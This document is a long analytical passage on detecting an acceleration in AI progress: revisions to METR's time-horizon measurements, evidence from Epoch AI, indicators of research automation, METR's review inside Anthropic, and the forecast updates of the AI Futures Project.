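The long-run doubling time stayed the same, partly because METR had to reuse its old scores for models from before 2023. The drop in the post-2023 doubling time from 165 to 131 days came mostly from the change in tasks. The new set lowered the time-horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the trend steeper. A reader comparing the two publications would have seen progress since 2023 speed up by a quarter, although both covered mostly the same models. METR describes the trend as somewhat sensitive to the mix of tasks.

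For the November 2026 update, Kinniment and colleagues added more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than any in the original set. They found a doubling time of about 3.6 months on both the old tasks and the new ones. This agreement is stronger evidence than another estimate on the old tasks would have been, because the January revision had shown how much changing the tasks can change the slope.

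### How long it took to notice

The next table follows a few leading models. The horizons are METR's January estimates, except for Claude Opus 4.6, which METR measured in February.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Months per doubling since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | – |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 5 minutes | 27 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 2.6 |
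| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 3.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 2.1 |

Horizons barely moved for 14 months and then rose twelvefold in nine. On these numbers the change falls between May 2024 and February 2025, a stretch that includes OpenAI's first model trained to reason step by step, in September 2024. Epoch AI puts it a little earlier on its Capabilities Index, in early 2024, as Todd notes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*

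METR's remark of March 2025 was the first suspicion, and the January revision found the faster pace again with more models and more tasks. Then in April 2026, in Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), researchers tested directly whether one steady trend could explain the data. Counting from January 2024, the delays are:

| Date | Evidence for the faster pace | Months since January 2024 | Doublings since then, at 3.6 months each |
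|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Six models suggest it | 14 | 3.9 |
| January 2026 | METR finds it on the enlarged task set | 24 | 6.7 |
| April 2026 | Epoch AI compares it with a steady trend | 27 | 7.5 |
| November 2026 | METR finds it on new, longer tasks | 34 | 9.4 |

It took 14 months to suspect the change and two years to confirm it reasonably well. If the change began with the reasoning models of September 2024, the delays were 6 and 16 months. Either way, AI time horizons doubled at least four times before the evidence was good.

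Some of this delay arose because METR published its first time horizons in March 2025 and calculated the earlier points retrospectively, so nobody had a series to watch during the first 14 months. But an ideal monitor would not have been much quicker. When the doubling time falls from seven months to 3.6, new models rise a further 0.135 doublings above the old trend line each month. Suppose the monitor knew the old line exactly, tested one leading model every ten weeks, and ran the CUSUM rule with the earlier threshold of 4.1. With an error of 0.6 doublings in each score, the alarm would come after 9 to 12 months. With an error of 0.9 doublings, it would come after 14 months, which is when METR made its remark.

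Planners who relied on the old slope in the meantime would have been badly misled. Extrapolating from GPT-4's release with a seven-month doubling time gives a 12-hour horizon in September 2027, but Opus 4.6 reached it 19 months earlier.

How much a two-year confirmation delay matters depends on whether doublings keep getting shorter. In the ten-doubling example, the delay leaves a year of warning if doublings stay at 3.6 months, but confirmation comes just too late if each doubling is 10% shorter than the last.

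### One change of slope or a continuing curve

The trend may have steepened once, when developers scaled up reinforcement learning, and stayed straight since. It may instead have been curving upward all along, with the curve becoming large enough to see only in 2024.

Epoch AI ran the most directly relevant test. It used four measures: METR's time horizons, Epoch's own capabilities index, a combined mathematics index, and an index built from WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning problems. For each measure, Epoch fitted eight curves, ranging from a single straight line to a hyperbola, to the data up to some date. It used them to predict the following months, then moved the date forward and repeated the process. Only the predictions were scored, so a more flexible curve got no credit for fitting past data more closely.

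On three of the four measures, the best forecasts came from two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration, perhaps because it allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent training hasn't targeted. It also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a change in trend would have been hard to detect.

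That favours a single change of slope, but not decisively. On any one measure, several curved fits also forecast well, and Epoch AI concludes that it can't pin down the growth rate. It is also hard to attribute the change to reinforcement learning, because in the same few months developers also used more compute to run each model and had models write out their reasoning before answering.

The points since 2024 suggest the same thing. From GPT-4o to Opus 4.6, the horizon doubled about seven times. If each doubling had taken 10% less time than the last, the seventh would have taken about half as long as the first. But the doubling times in the table are 2.6, 3.7 and 2.1 months, which do not shrink steadily, and the 3.6-month figure from November 2026 also fits a straight line.

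We can learn very little from the last of those stretches, though, because METR's interval for Opus 4.6 is consistent with anything from no growth after Opus 4.5 to the horizon doubling every three weeks.

The case for a new acceleration was strongest in spring 2026. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview two months after Opus 4.6, and the company's own benchmark index showed about six months of progress between them. Todd suggested that the result could be a fluke, or that Anthropic could have made an unusually large increase in compute that it couldn't keep repeating (Mythos cost about five times as much to use). More worryingly, AI could be learning general skills that carry over to tasks of any length, or it could already be speeding up Anthropic's research several times over.

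Todd thought the first two most plausible and doubted the last. Anthropic's researchers estimated their own productivity gain at about fourfold, but Todd preferred an outside estimate of 1.6-fold, which would speed up overall progress only about 1.2-fold. Opus 4.7, which Anthropic announced nine days after Mythos, returned to the earlier trend. That supports Todd's caution, although nine days was too short for Mythos to have contributed much to Opus 4.7. The question has since reopened, but only for Anthropic, where METR found a roughly twofold speed-up of uncertain cause, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026).

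### Forecasts that missed in both directions

A single change in slope could also reverse. Early in 2026 some forecasters expected the pace to return to seven-month doublings during 2026 or 2027, because companies could multiply their spending on reinforcement learning tenfold only while it was a small part of the total. Once it took a large share, it could grow only as fast as their compute. By November METR's estimate had not shown this slowdown, but a doubling time averaged over a long period would be slow to show it, so the forecast could still come true.

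Others had expected faster progress. Ryan Greenblatt had seen good arguments for very fast progress in 2025, which might have meant 8-hour horizons by August, but GPT-5's horizon was a little over two hours (*My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, 2025). Greenblatt put the doubling time at about 135 days in 2025, 185 in 2024 and 210 historically, and judged progress to be perhaps 50% faster than before. So 19 months after January 2024, someone following the data closely still saw only a modest acceleration. Opus 4.6 passed the 8-hour mark six months later.

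Cotra erred the other way. On 14 January 2026 she forecast that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with 15 and 40 hours as her 20th and 80th percentiles. The best measured model then had a time horizon of about five hours. Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours within weeks, and by March she was guessing more than 100 hours by December.

Cotra based the forecast on the doubling time for 2019 to 2025, which implied a time horizon of a little under 20 hours, and raised it somewhat in case the recent pace was faster. A constant doubling time of 3.6 months would have given about 60 hours. Most of Cotra's error therefore came from giving too little weight to a faster pace that METR had already flagged, and it can be explained without faster-than-exponential growth. Even the revised guess of 100 hours requires only three doublings in ten months, which is roughly the pace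 since 2024.

### A scale that runs out of tasks

METR can measure a model's time horizon well only if its test set includes tasks that the model fails. Those are long tasks, and there aren't many. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers the three months to February, describes the set as already "nearly saturated" after it was enlarged in January. Cotra counts 19 software tasks in the enlarged set that would take a person more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time.

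In May 2026 METR estimated the time horizon of an early version of Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. The interval spans 2.7 doublings, or about ten months of progress at the recent pace. Its upper end is well above the length of the longest task in the set, about 30 hours. METR added its warning about readings above 16 hours on the same day, and the series had no new points until the November update. At the recent pace, horizons would have doubled nearly twice in those six months, while people were arguing over whether Mythos had broken the trend.

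METR usually has about four people attempt each task, so timing a single 100-hour task would take about 400 hours of skilled work, or ten working weeks, and that time doubles with each doubling of the horizon. METR has mostly used estimates instead. It had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in the January set.

Inaccurate human completion times are less of a problem for detecting a change in the pace of AI progress than for measuring how capable a model is. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated METR's analysis while allowing for uncertainty in the human times. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a consistent timing error as large as the spread between people could raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The analysis couldn't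 rule out that METR had assigned stronger people to the harder tasks. That would make long tasks look shorter than they are, and the error would grow as models became more capable.

Equal steps on the time-horizon scale may also differ in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian) estimates how hard each task is for AI and compares that with how long it takes people. Longer tasks are harder over most of the range, but between 2 and 30 minutes difficulty hardly increases with length. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for an AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although the two steps have the same height on the chart.

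Nguyen and Fithian's results are evidence that the acceleration is not an artefact of the tasks, even though the leading models crossed that flat, easy stretch between GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, exactly when the pace seemed to change. METR's method assumes that difficulty rises evenly with task length, so it draws a straight line through the flat stretch. After rescaling, its published horizons are almost identical to a plain score of each model's ability that doesn't depend on where the flat stretch falls. The rise in the chart therefore reflects a rise in ability on these tasks, even if "time horizon" is a slightly inaccurate name for it.

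Their warning about the future is harder to answer. Difficulty for AI may not rise with task length at the same rate around 100 or 500 hours as it does around 1 or 5. If it rises more slowly, the chart would bend upward even with no change in the pace of research. If it rises more steeply, a real acceleration could look like a straight line. Nguyen and Fithian recommend publishing a plot of difficulty against human time alongside the horizons, so that a monitor could tell which had happened.

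### Work that a program can't check

A program could score all of METR's earlier tasks against clear success criteria. METR later found that agents do much worse when people judge their output as a whole. The November tasks required more judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored these and found none useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

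This is probably because reinforcement learning works best where a program can check each attempt, while it may take months to learn whether a research direction is good. Epoch AI is cautious about its own result for the same reason, since the three measures that accelerated consist mostly of programming and mathematics.

Measurements from inside companies suggest that time horizons are much shorter in staff use than on benchmarks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark-based horizons at 80% success with figures that OpenAI and Google released on their own staff's use of AI. For the same models, the benchmark-based horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than an extrapolation of METR's chart would predict.

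Naam converted scores on a general benchmark index into time horizons because METR had not measured these models directly. The exact ratios therefore deserve little weight. Some of the real tasks may also have been impossible for anyone, which would greatly lower a time horizon measured at an 80% success rate. Still, a 30-fold gap is nearly five doublings. Someone who cares about AI doing ordinary research work would put the dangerous level much further up METR's scale than someone who takes the chart's hours literally.

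### When the horizon could go to infinity

Unlike most measures of ability, a time horizon could become infinite. Ord points out that this could happen without similar gains in other abilities, in which case a bend in the chart would be a false signal of general acceleration.

Cotra describes how it could come about. A one-hour job such as debugging a failing test is nearly impossible to split among several people, because each step depends on the one before. A month-long project is easier to split, and teams nearly always divide a project of several person-years into smaller pieces. If AI agents could do any 80-hour task, and other agents could cut projects into 80-hour pieces and keep good records, they might finish software projects of any size. Their horizon would then have no upper limit, even though dividing the work was the only new skill they had learned since mastering 80-hour tasks.

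She doubts that this would work completely. Splitting a six-month project into pieces that people can do without understanding the whole might itself be a two-month task. A reader of Todd's essay objected that a junior developer who handles multiweek tasks well isn't necessarily as good as a senior one at steering a project for years. Planning over years seems to be a separate skill, and if it is, the time horizon would keep rising at an ordinary pace.

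METR's definition of a task prevents the simplest form of the problem, in which a bundle of short tasks counts as one long task. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, since anyone could split them up. But applying that rule strictly to big software projects might leave very few true year-long tasks for measuring time horizons.

One of Cotra's colleagues at METR suggested measuring a task's difficulty by the calendar time a large team would need, instead of the time one person would need. The two are about equal for tasks of up to about 20 hours, so the choice has made no difference so far. For longer tasks, the usual one-person measure could bend upward while the team measure stayed straight. Cotra expected this to begin in about March 2026 if the idea was right. Kinniment and colleagues' trend on much longer tasks is straight and shows no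 sign of it yet.

Publishing the two measures side by side would help people monitoring the trend interpret a bend in it. If only the single-person measure bent, agents would have become able to take on software projects of any size, which would alarm anyone worried about cyberattacks. But it would be weak evidence that AI research was speeding up, because research also depends on choosing which projects are worth starting, and the evaluations that models designed for METR suggest they are still poor at that.

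## Watching research automation instead of benchmark scores

Benchmark scores show faster research only after a delay. AI tools take over part of the research, and researchers find improvements sooner. The company then trains a model that uses those improvements, and evaluators test it and compare it with the old trend. Someone who could watch the research itself would see an acceleration begin months before it appeared in the scores.

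The change should also be larger at the start of the chain. Cotra shows this by working backwards from a company whose models improve twice as fast as before. Models improve partly because training runs get bigger and partly because software gets better. If only software speeds up, a company that used to get half of its progress from software needs software to improve three times as fast to double overall progress. Software progress in turn depends on researchers' work and on compute for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter about equally, so tripling the pace of software progress takes nine times as much research work.

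The table applies these assumptions to smaller and larger gains. Its last column is for an ideal monitor of time horizons. This observer knows that horizons had been doubling every 3.6 months, tests a new model every month with an error of 0.6 doublings, and uses the CUSUM rule with the earlier threshold of 4.1.

| Research labour | Software progress | Overall progress | Months until scores show it |
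|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 1.4× | 1.2× | 14 |
| 4× | 2× | 1.5× | 8 |
| 9× | 3× | 2× | 5 |
| 16× | 4× | 2.5× | 4 |

If AI doubled the work that researchers got done, the trend in benchmark scores would steepen by only a fifth, and even this monitor would take more than a year to detect the change. A good measure of research labour would show the doubling as it happened, but nobody has one.

### What a monitor could count

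When AI speeds up research, four quantities should change: the share of the work that AI does, how much each researcher gets done, how fast algorithms improve, and how spending is split between people and compute. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the research organisation GovAI, recommends that companies and outside groups track 14 metrics, including these four.

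Two proposed ways to measure AI's share of the work are to use software that records how researchers spend their time and to list what AI systems are allowed to do without a person's approval. To measure researcher productivity, a company can survey its staff cheaply or run expensive experiments that compare people, AI systems and mixed teams on the same tasks.

Algorithmic progress here means the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a fixed score. This measure excludes the effect of bigger training runs, so it should speed up more than the overall trend, as in the table's second column.

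A company can easily calculate compute's share of its research spending, but the share is hard to interpret. It could rise because the company is paying for AI labour instead of hiring people, or because compute has become cheaper. Cheaper compute led companies to buy more of it per employee long before AI did much of their research. The share is more informative if the company also reports what the compute is for, because a shift in spending towards running AI systems inside the company is better evidence of automation than spending on larger training runs.

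*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), gives a different account of the timing. It classes information about companies' use of AI as a trailing indicator, because a model can do a task before staff start delegating it. Benchmarks of research skills would give an earlier signal. The two views are compatible, since usage trails the abilities of the current model but comes before those of the next one, which staff are using the current model to build.

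Research benchmarks are lacking for the tasks that matter most. Toner and colleagues arrange research tasks as a ladder whose rungs, from lowest to highest, are engineering, running experiments, having ideas and setting strategy. They knew of no benchmarks for the top two rungs, and they warn that data on them may not appear until shortly before full automation. METR's November task of designing new evaluations is a rough attempt to test the third rung, and the models did badly on it. Toner and colleagues suggest timing how long AI takes to get from each rung to the next. Hiring could be slower to change than any of these measures, because a company may sideline its researchers before it stops recruiting them.

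### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR looked for this kind of evidence inside Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people interviewed some 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's description of the access as unprecedented. The access included metrics on pre-training and reinforcement learning, Anthropic's own analyses of how much AI was speeding it up, and forecasts for a future model. However, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR could not freely use internal systems or unreleased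 models.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It called the estimate highly uncertain and would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. The published number behind the estimate comes from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, where scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4.

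The central public number is therefore a capability trend, the kind of evidence that research indicators were supposed to improve on. It has an advantage over outside charts because it includes models that Anthropic had not released. Mowshowitz argues that someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview and an otherwise unchanged pace. That reading no longer works once the internal models are added, and the estimated speed-up rises from about 1.7 to 1.9.

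The evidence about causes is mostly secret. METR guessed that AI had caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, and stressed how uncertain this was. It thought other factors had probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025 and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it.

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the report, and METR had the right to disclose when it did so and whether the findings depended on what it removed. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to keep confidential information from helping other developers. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, which staff at both organizations were unsure how to combine. Readers therefore can't check the 80% figure, which even people who saw all the evidence considered tentative.

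The assessment also shows how long inside knowledge takes to become public. In its public risk report for August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet" twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same report put the central estimate just below two and called a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

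The difference between "not yet" and "plausibly" matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a twofold speed-up that is plausibly due to AI. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the company's models as of 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. METR published this on 5 November, 16 weeks later, which is about how long the time horizon has recently taken to double. Cotra points out that by then Anthropic had told investors it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and she thinks it already had.

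### Anthropic's own figures

*Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which Anthropic published in September 2026, reports how much AI research AI does, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its compute. Campbell (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Leads" means that Claude does most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person only supervises. Claude was at least collaborating on more than 90% of the measured work, but it did none of it without human involvement.

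*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, describes how Anthropic measures research automation. Anthropic took about 15,000 research tasks from July's internal work records, messages and documents, and sorted them into several hundred categories. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude graded how automated it was. This makes the index easy enough to repeat every month, but it also means Claude grades its own contribution, and outsiders can't tell whether the grades have drifted.

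A share can't go above 100%, which makes it hard to project. If Claude's share keeps rising by 25 percentage points every six months, it passes 90% around the end of 2027. If it follows an S-shaped curve instead, as the spread of new technologies often does, the same two readings put it at 90% in February 2027. Two readings aren't enough to choose between these projections.

The automated share of research tasks also becomes less informative as it nears 100%. If tasks must be combined in fixed proportions, a rise from 90% to 99% is only nine points, but it raises the limit on output from tenfold to a hundredfold. Monitors would do better to track the share of tasks that people still do, because each time that share halves, the limit doubles.

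Measures of productivity tend to be too high. Anthropic found that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but said this almost certainly overstated the real gain. Self-reports are higher still. According to Cotra, Anthropic staff informally estimated their speed-up from internal models at about twelvefold, up from about fourfold in the spring.

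Cotra thinks the twelvefold figure fits METR's finding surprisingly well. She starts from a labour speed-up of four to nine times and raises it to about ten, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so AI has to help more and more to hold the new pace. But the fit depends on the overall speed-up being close to twofold. The next table works backwards from other values in METR's range, again assuming that software supplied half of the earlier progress and not yet allowing for harder ideas.

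| Overall speed-up | Where the figure comes from | Software progress | Research labour needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1× | Lowest alternative analysis | 1.2× | 1.4× |
| 1.4× | All developers' models included | 1.8× | 3× |
| 1.9× | Main estimate | 2.8× | 8× |
| 2.9× | Highest alternative analysis | 4.8× | 23× |

This range includes both a twelvefold speed-up and one of less than twofold. Labour is the more sensitive signal, and for the same reason, small errors in the overall pace become very large errors in the estimate of labour.

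Anthropic's automation index provides another check on the self-reports. Suppose the 26% of work that Claude leads used to take 26% of researchers' time and now takes none. That alone would raise output by about a third. For researchers to get ten times as much done, AI would also have to make the other 74% more than seven times as fast, which is a lot for work that people still lead. The share has probably risen since August, which would narrow the gap, and researchers can drop slow tasks in favour of ones that AI does well. Even so, the 26% share is hard to reconcile with a tenfold gain, and the self-reports are more likely to be wrong.

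METR had objected to Anthropic's use of such reports before. In a review published in May, METR (2026) found that a staff survey in the company's February risk report provided little evidence about the level of risk. The sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". In its argument from the survey, Anthropic also overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it. METR recommended better surveys and more leading indicators.

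Controlled trials would be a better test than surveys, but they have been difficult to run. In a METR trial with data from February to June 2025, experienced open-source developers took 20% longer on tasks when they used AI. METR began a larger trial with newer tools that August, but *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (METR, 2026) concluded that the new data were too unreliable to measure the current effect. The 2025 result is now too old to be much help in judging models that lead a quarter of a company's research.

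Outsiders see even good indicators only if companies release them. Chan and Huamani (2026) point out in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that AI companies have supplied most of what the public knows about AI and its risks. While preparing to sell shares to the public, Anthropic invited METR in, but other companies can decline to do the same unless governments require them to report.

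### Whether AI caused the speed-up

Faster AI progress gives less warning if AI itself is causing the speedup, because better AI then speeds up progress further. Two critics doubt that AI has contributed as much to the speedup as METR guessed.

After the assessment came out, *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a pseudonymous writer's comment thread begun in 2024, compared companies' separate trends on the public Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's trend became about twice as steep in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's did not change then but steepened by a similar factor in late 2025. Each company sped up once, so the simplest explanation may be that large-scale reinforcement learning sped up progress at Anthropic a year later than at OpenAI. Nobody credited AI agents with OpenAI's speed-up, because agents in 2024 were not good enough to have caused it.

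Anthropic's automation index partly supports this. The faster pace dates from October 2025, but Claude was still leading less than 1% of the research in February 2026, so AI-led research can't have started the acceleration, though AI that assisted people could have contributed. However, METR's 80% refers to the current acceleration, and reinforcement learning could have started a speed-up that AI now sustains. If reinforcement learning is still the main cause, the pace should drop once Anthropic can no longer multiply its spending on it.

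Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, accepts that AI made researchers more productive but thinks METR overlooked Anthropic's strong incentive to increase its research compute in step. Researchers who have more ideas need more experiments. Tadepalli uses a formula in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, so quadrupling labour alone speeds up software progress 2.1-fold, and quadrupling research compute as well speeds it up fourfold. Allowing for the extra compute brings AI's share of the acceleration below half.

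METR is confident that training compute doesn't explain the speed-up, but that doesn't rule out a contribution from compute for experiments, which is a separate input. AI may have caused the extra compute indirectly, by making it worth buying, but the distinction still matters for a forecast. A company can keep adding automated researchers through better software, but it can't keep multiplying its research compute faster than it can obtain chips. A speed-up that relied on both would weaken when chips ran short.

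### Whether more data could settle the question

CSET held a workshop in July 2025 with people from AI companies, government, universities and civil society. Those with strong views mostly expected either rapid progress to very advanced AI or slower progress that levels off. Toner and colleagues found that each camp could explain away evidence for the other's view. If models struggle to operate a mouse and keyboard, some see a limit on their general intelligence and others see poor software tools that someone will soon fix. If AI takes over more research tasks, some see the start of a feedback loop and others see AI finishing the tasks that are easiest to specify and check. Toner and colleagues concluded that new data may not resolve the disagreement, so it could be difficult to detect an intelligence explosion in advance or to rule one out.

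METR's assessment came ten months after their report, and much of it can also be read both ways. It covers well-specified tasks, which a sceptic would expect AI to automate before it gets stuck. METR saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, but a bottleneck that has not yet begun to matter can't be distinguished from no bottleneck at all. Anthropic also redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks.

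Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, nevertheless learned a good deal from it, by separating two questions. On how soon AI will fully automate AI research, Davidson made a strong update towards earlier dates, as did many other forecasters, because AI is already better at research than he had realised and is improving faster. On whether progress will then keep accelerating with compute held fixed, he made only a moderate update, which he reached by taking the feedback loop one link at a time:

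- **From better AI to more research labour.** This link is much stronger than he had thought, since a moderate rise in capability brought a large rise in labour.
- **From more labour to more research effort.** Progress doubled without running into a shortage of compute. That rules out the view that compute and labour are strict complements, but a shortage could still appear later.
- **From more effort to better AI.** This link is a little stronger than he had thought, because some of the recent gains, such as those from reinforcement learning, came more easily than earlier ones.

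Davidson's conclusion about the second link depends on his argument against the strict view, which is that labour growth had accelerated but research compute growth had not. Tadepalli, writing 16 days later, argued that research compute had probably accelerated too. If so, even a strong believer in compute bottlenecks would expect a twofold speed-up, and Davidson's moderate update should be smaller. Anthropic could settle this by publishing how its research compute has grown.

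Better data could also narrow estimates of the returns to research effort, *r*, which determine whether doubling times keep shrinking after full automation. If a company published its yearly gains in compute efficiency, along with the growth of its human labour, AI labour and research compute, outsiders could estimate *r* from current data instead of paper counts. Anthropic's three chosen measurements do not include compute efficiency. The estimate would still describe returns only up to now, and CSET's difficulty would remain, because *r* could fall once compute stops growing.

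Davidson adds that people would be in trouble even without an explosion, because full automation alone would make progress two to three times as fast. In the ten-doubling example with constant doubling times, tripling the pace would cut the lead time from 36 months to 12, less than the 14.2 months in the 24% case.

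## What forecast scenarios imply about the time left after an alarm

Forecasters can estimate how much time an alarm leaves by quantifying the feedback loop. The AI Futures Project, a non-profit run by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published such an estimate last month. In April 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which a fictional company automates its own research during 2027. The group has since moved its forecast dates five times, sometimes because AI surprised the forecasters and sometimes because they found mistakes in their model.

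### A curve that hardly depends on where it starts

In AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* (2025), Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic estimated when AI would be able to do all the coding at a leading AI company, which they called a superhuman coder. One of their methods extended METR's time horizons, the length of tasks AI can complete with an 80% success rate, to the length they thought a superhuman coder would need. They gave weight to both an exponential trend and a superexponential one, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. Lifland's median was 2027, with an 80% interval from 2025 to 2039.

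The blogger titotal objected that the superexponential curve reaches infinity at nearly the same date whatever the starting level. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, all future doublings together take ten times as long as the next one, so the total does not depend on the current time horizon. In the table below, the next doubling takes 4.5 months and the target is a 2,000-hour task, about one working year.

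| Time horizon today | Months to target, constant doublings | Months to target, each 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 102 | 41 |
| 1 minute | 76 | 37 |
| 1 hour | 49 | 31 |

On the superexponential curve, an AI that can do only one-second tasks today would be able to do a year's work on its own in under three and a half years. An AI that can already do one-hour tasks would reach that point only ten months sooner. The forecast depends far less on models' current level than on the length of the next doubling and the assumption that each doubling takes 10% less time than the last.

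The forecasters had a reason to expect growth to become faster than exponential. If AI will one day beat people at tasks of every length, its time horizon must become infinite on some date, which an exponential never does. A reader of the AI Futures Project blog called curves that reach infinity "unphysical" and thought an exponential was usually the right choice. The forecasters' argument does rule out exponential growth that continues forever, but it does not show when growth would speed up. It fits equally well with a horizon that doubles steadily until 2035 and then jumps, and with one whose doubling times are already shrinking.

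In *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, the forecasters accepted that the model had important limitations and a few errors. Fixing the problems that titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, found moved Lifland's median from August 2027 to November 2029. The forecasters still thought that a model plus intuition was better than intuition alone. They compared their work to war games about an invasion of Taiwan, which can help planners prepare even if they don't predict the war. They added that even their exponential option becomes faster than exponential once AI starts to speed up research.

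The repairs moved the date by 27 months without any new evidence about AI. That shift is longer than the lead time in the ten-doubling example with 10% shortening.

### Modelling the research instead of the curve

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced its first model with the *AI Futures Model* (2025), which relates the time horizon to effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms) instead of to the calendar. As AI takes over research work, effective compute grows faster and the time horizon rises with it. The simulation can therefore produce much of the bend in the calendar trend, which the first model had to assume. The better treatment of automation was the main reason the median date for full coding automation moved three to five years later.

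The superexponential assumption remains as a setting for how much easier or harder each doubling of the time horizon gets. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) lists this among the method's "huge weaknesses", because people disagree strongly about the setting and it can change the forecast greatly. It was also unclear what time horizon, if any finite one, would let AI replace a company's software engineers. The update therefore adds a method based on how much AI speeds up engineers. This method subtracts one from the speed-up, leaving the part that AI adds, and extrapolates how quickly that part doubles.

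The model doesn't assume an explosion. With Lifland's original settings, the median run took five years to get from automated coding to superintelligence. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected a faster transition, with personal medians of 2 and 1.5 years.

| Revision | Milestone | Change in the median date | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Superhuman coder (Lifland) | August 2027 to November 2029 | Errors in the model |
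| December 2025 | Full coding automation | 3 to 5 years later than in the April 2025 model | New model |
| April 2026 | Automated coder (Kokotajlo) | Late 2029 to mid-2028 | Faster time horizons |
| August 2026 | Forecasts overall | Slightly earlier | New methods and evidence |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher (Kokotajlo) | About the end of 2028 to 2027 | METR's assessment of Anthropic |

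The first two revisions came from rebuilding the model and moved the dates later. The other three followed new evidence and moved them earlier. For the April revision, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) cut its estimates of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months. Kokotajlo also lowered the time horizon needed to replace engineers from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. A monitor would see this pattern of successive earlier dates on an accelerating curve, but three revisions are too few to rule out chance.

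### The alarm of 10 November 2026

Five days after METR published its assessment of Anthropic, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used it in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* to estimate that AI was speeding up progress to 1.7 times its historical rate. Crediting AI with 80% of the extra pace in METR's main estimate gives this figure, since 1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model, which used Kokotajlo's settings, had put the probability of a speed-up of that size by November at less than 4%.

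The speed-up was also ahead of the scenario. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口：超级AI研究员可能明年就来* (2026), a Chinese news article, the group reproduced the rough course of *AI 2027* with its current model and found that the speed-up in the scenario reaches 1.7-fold only around April 2027, five months later.

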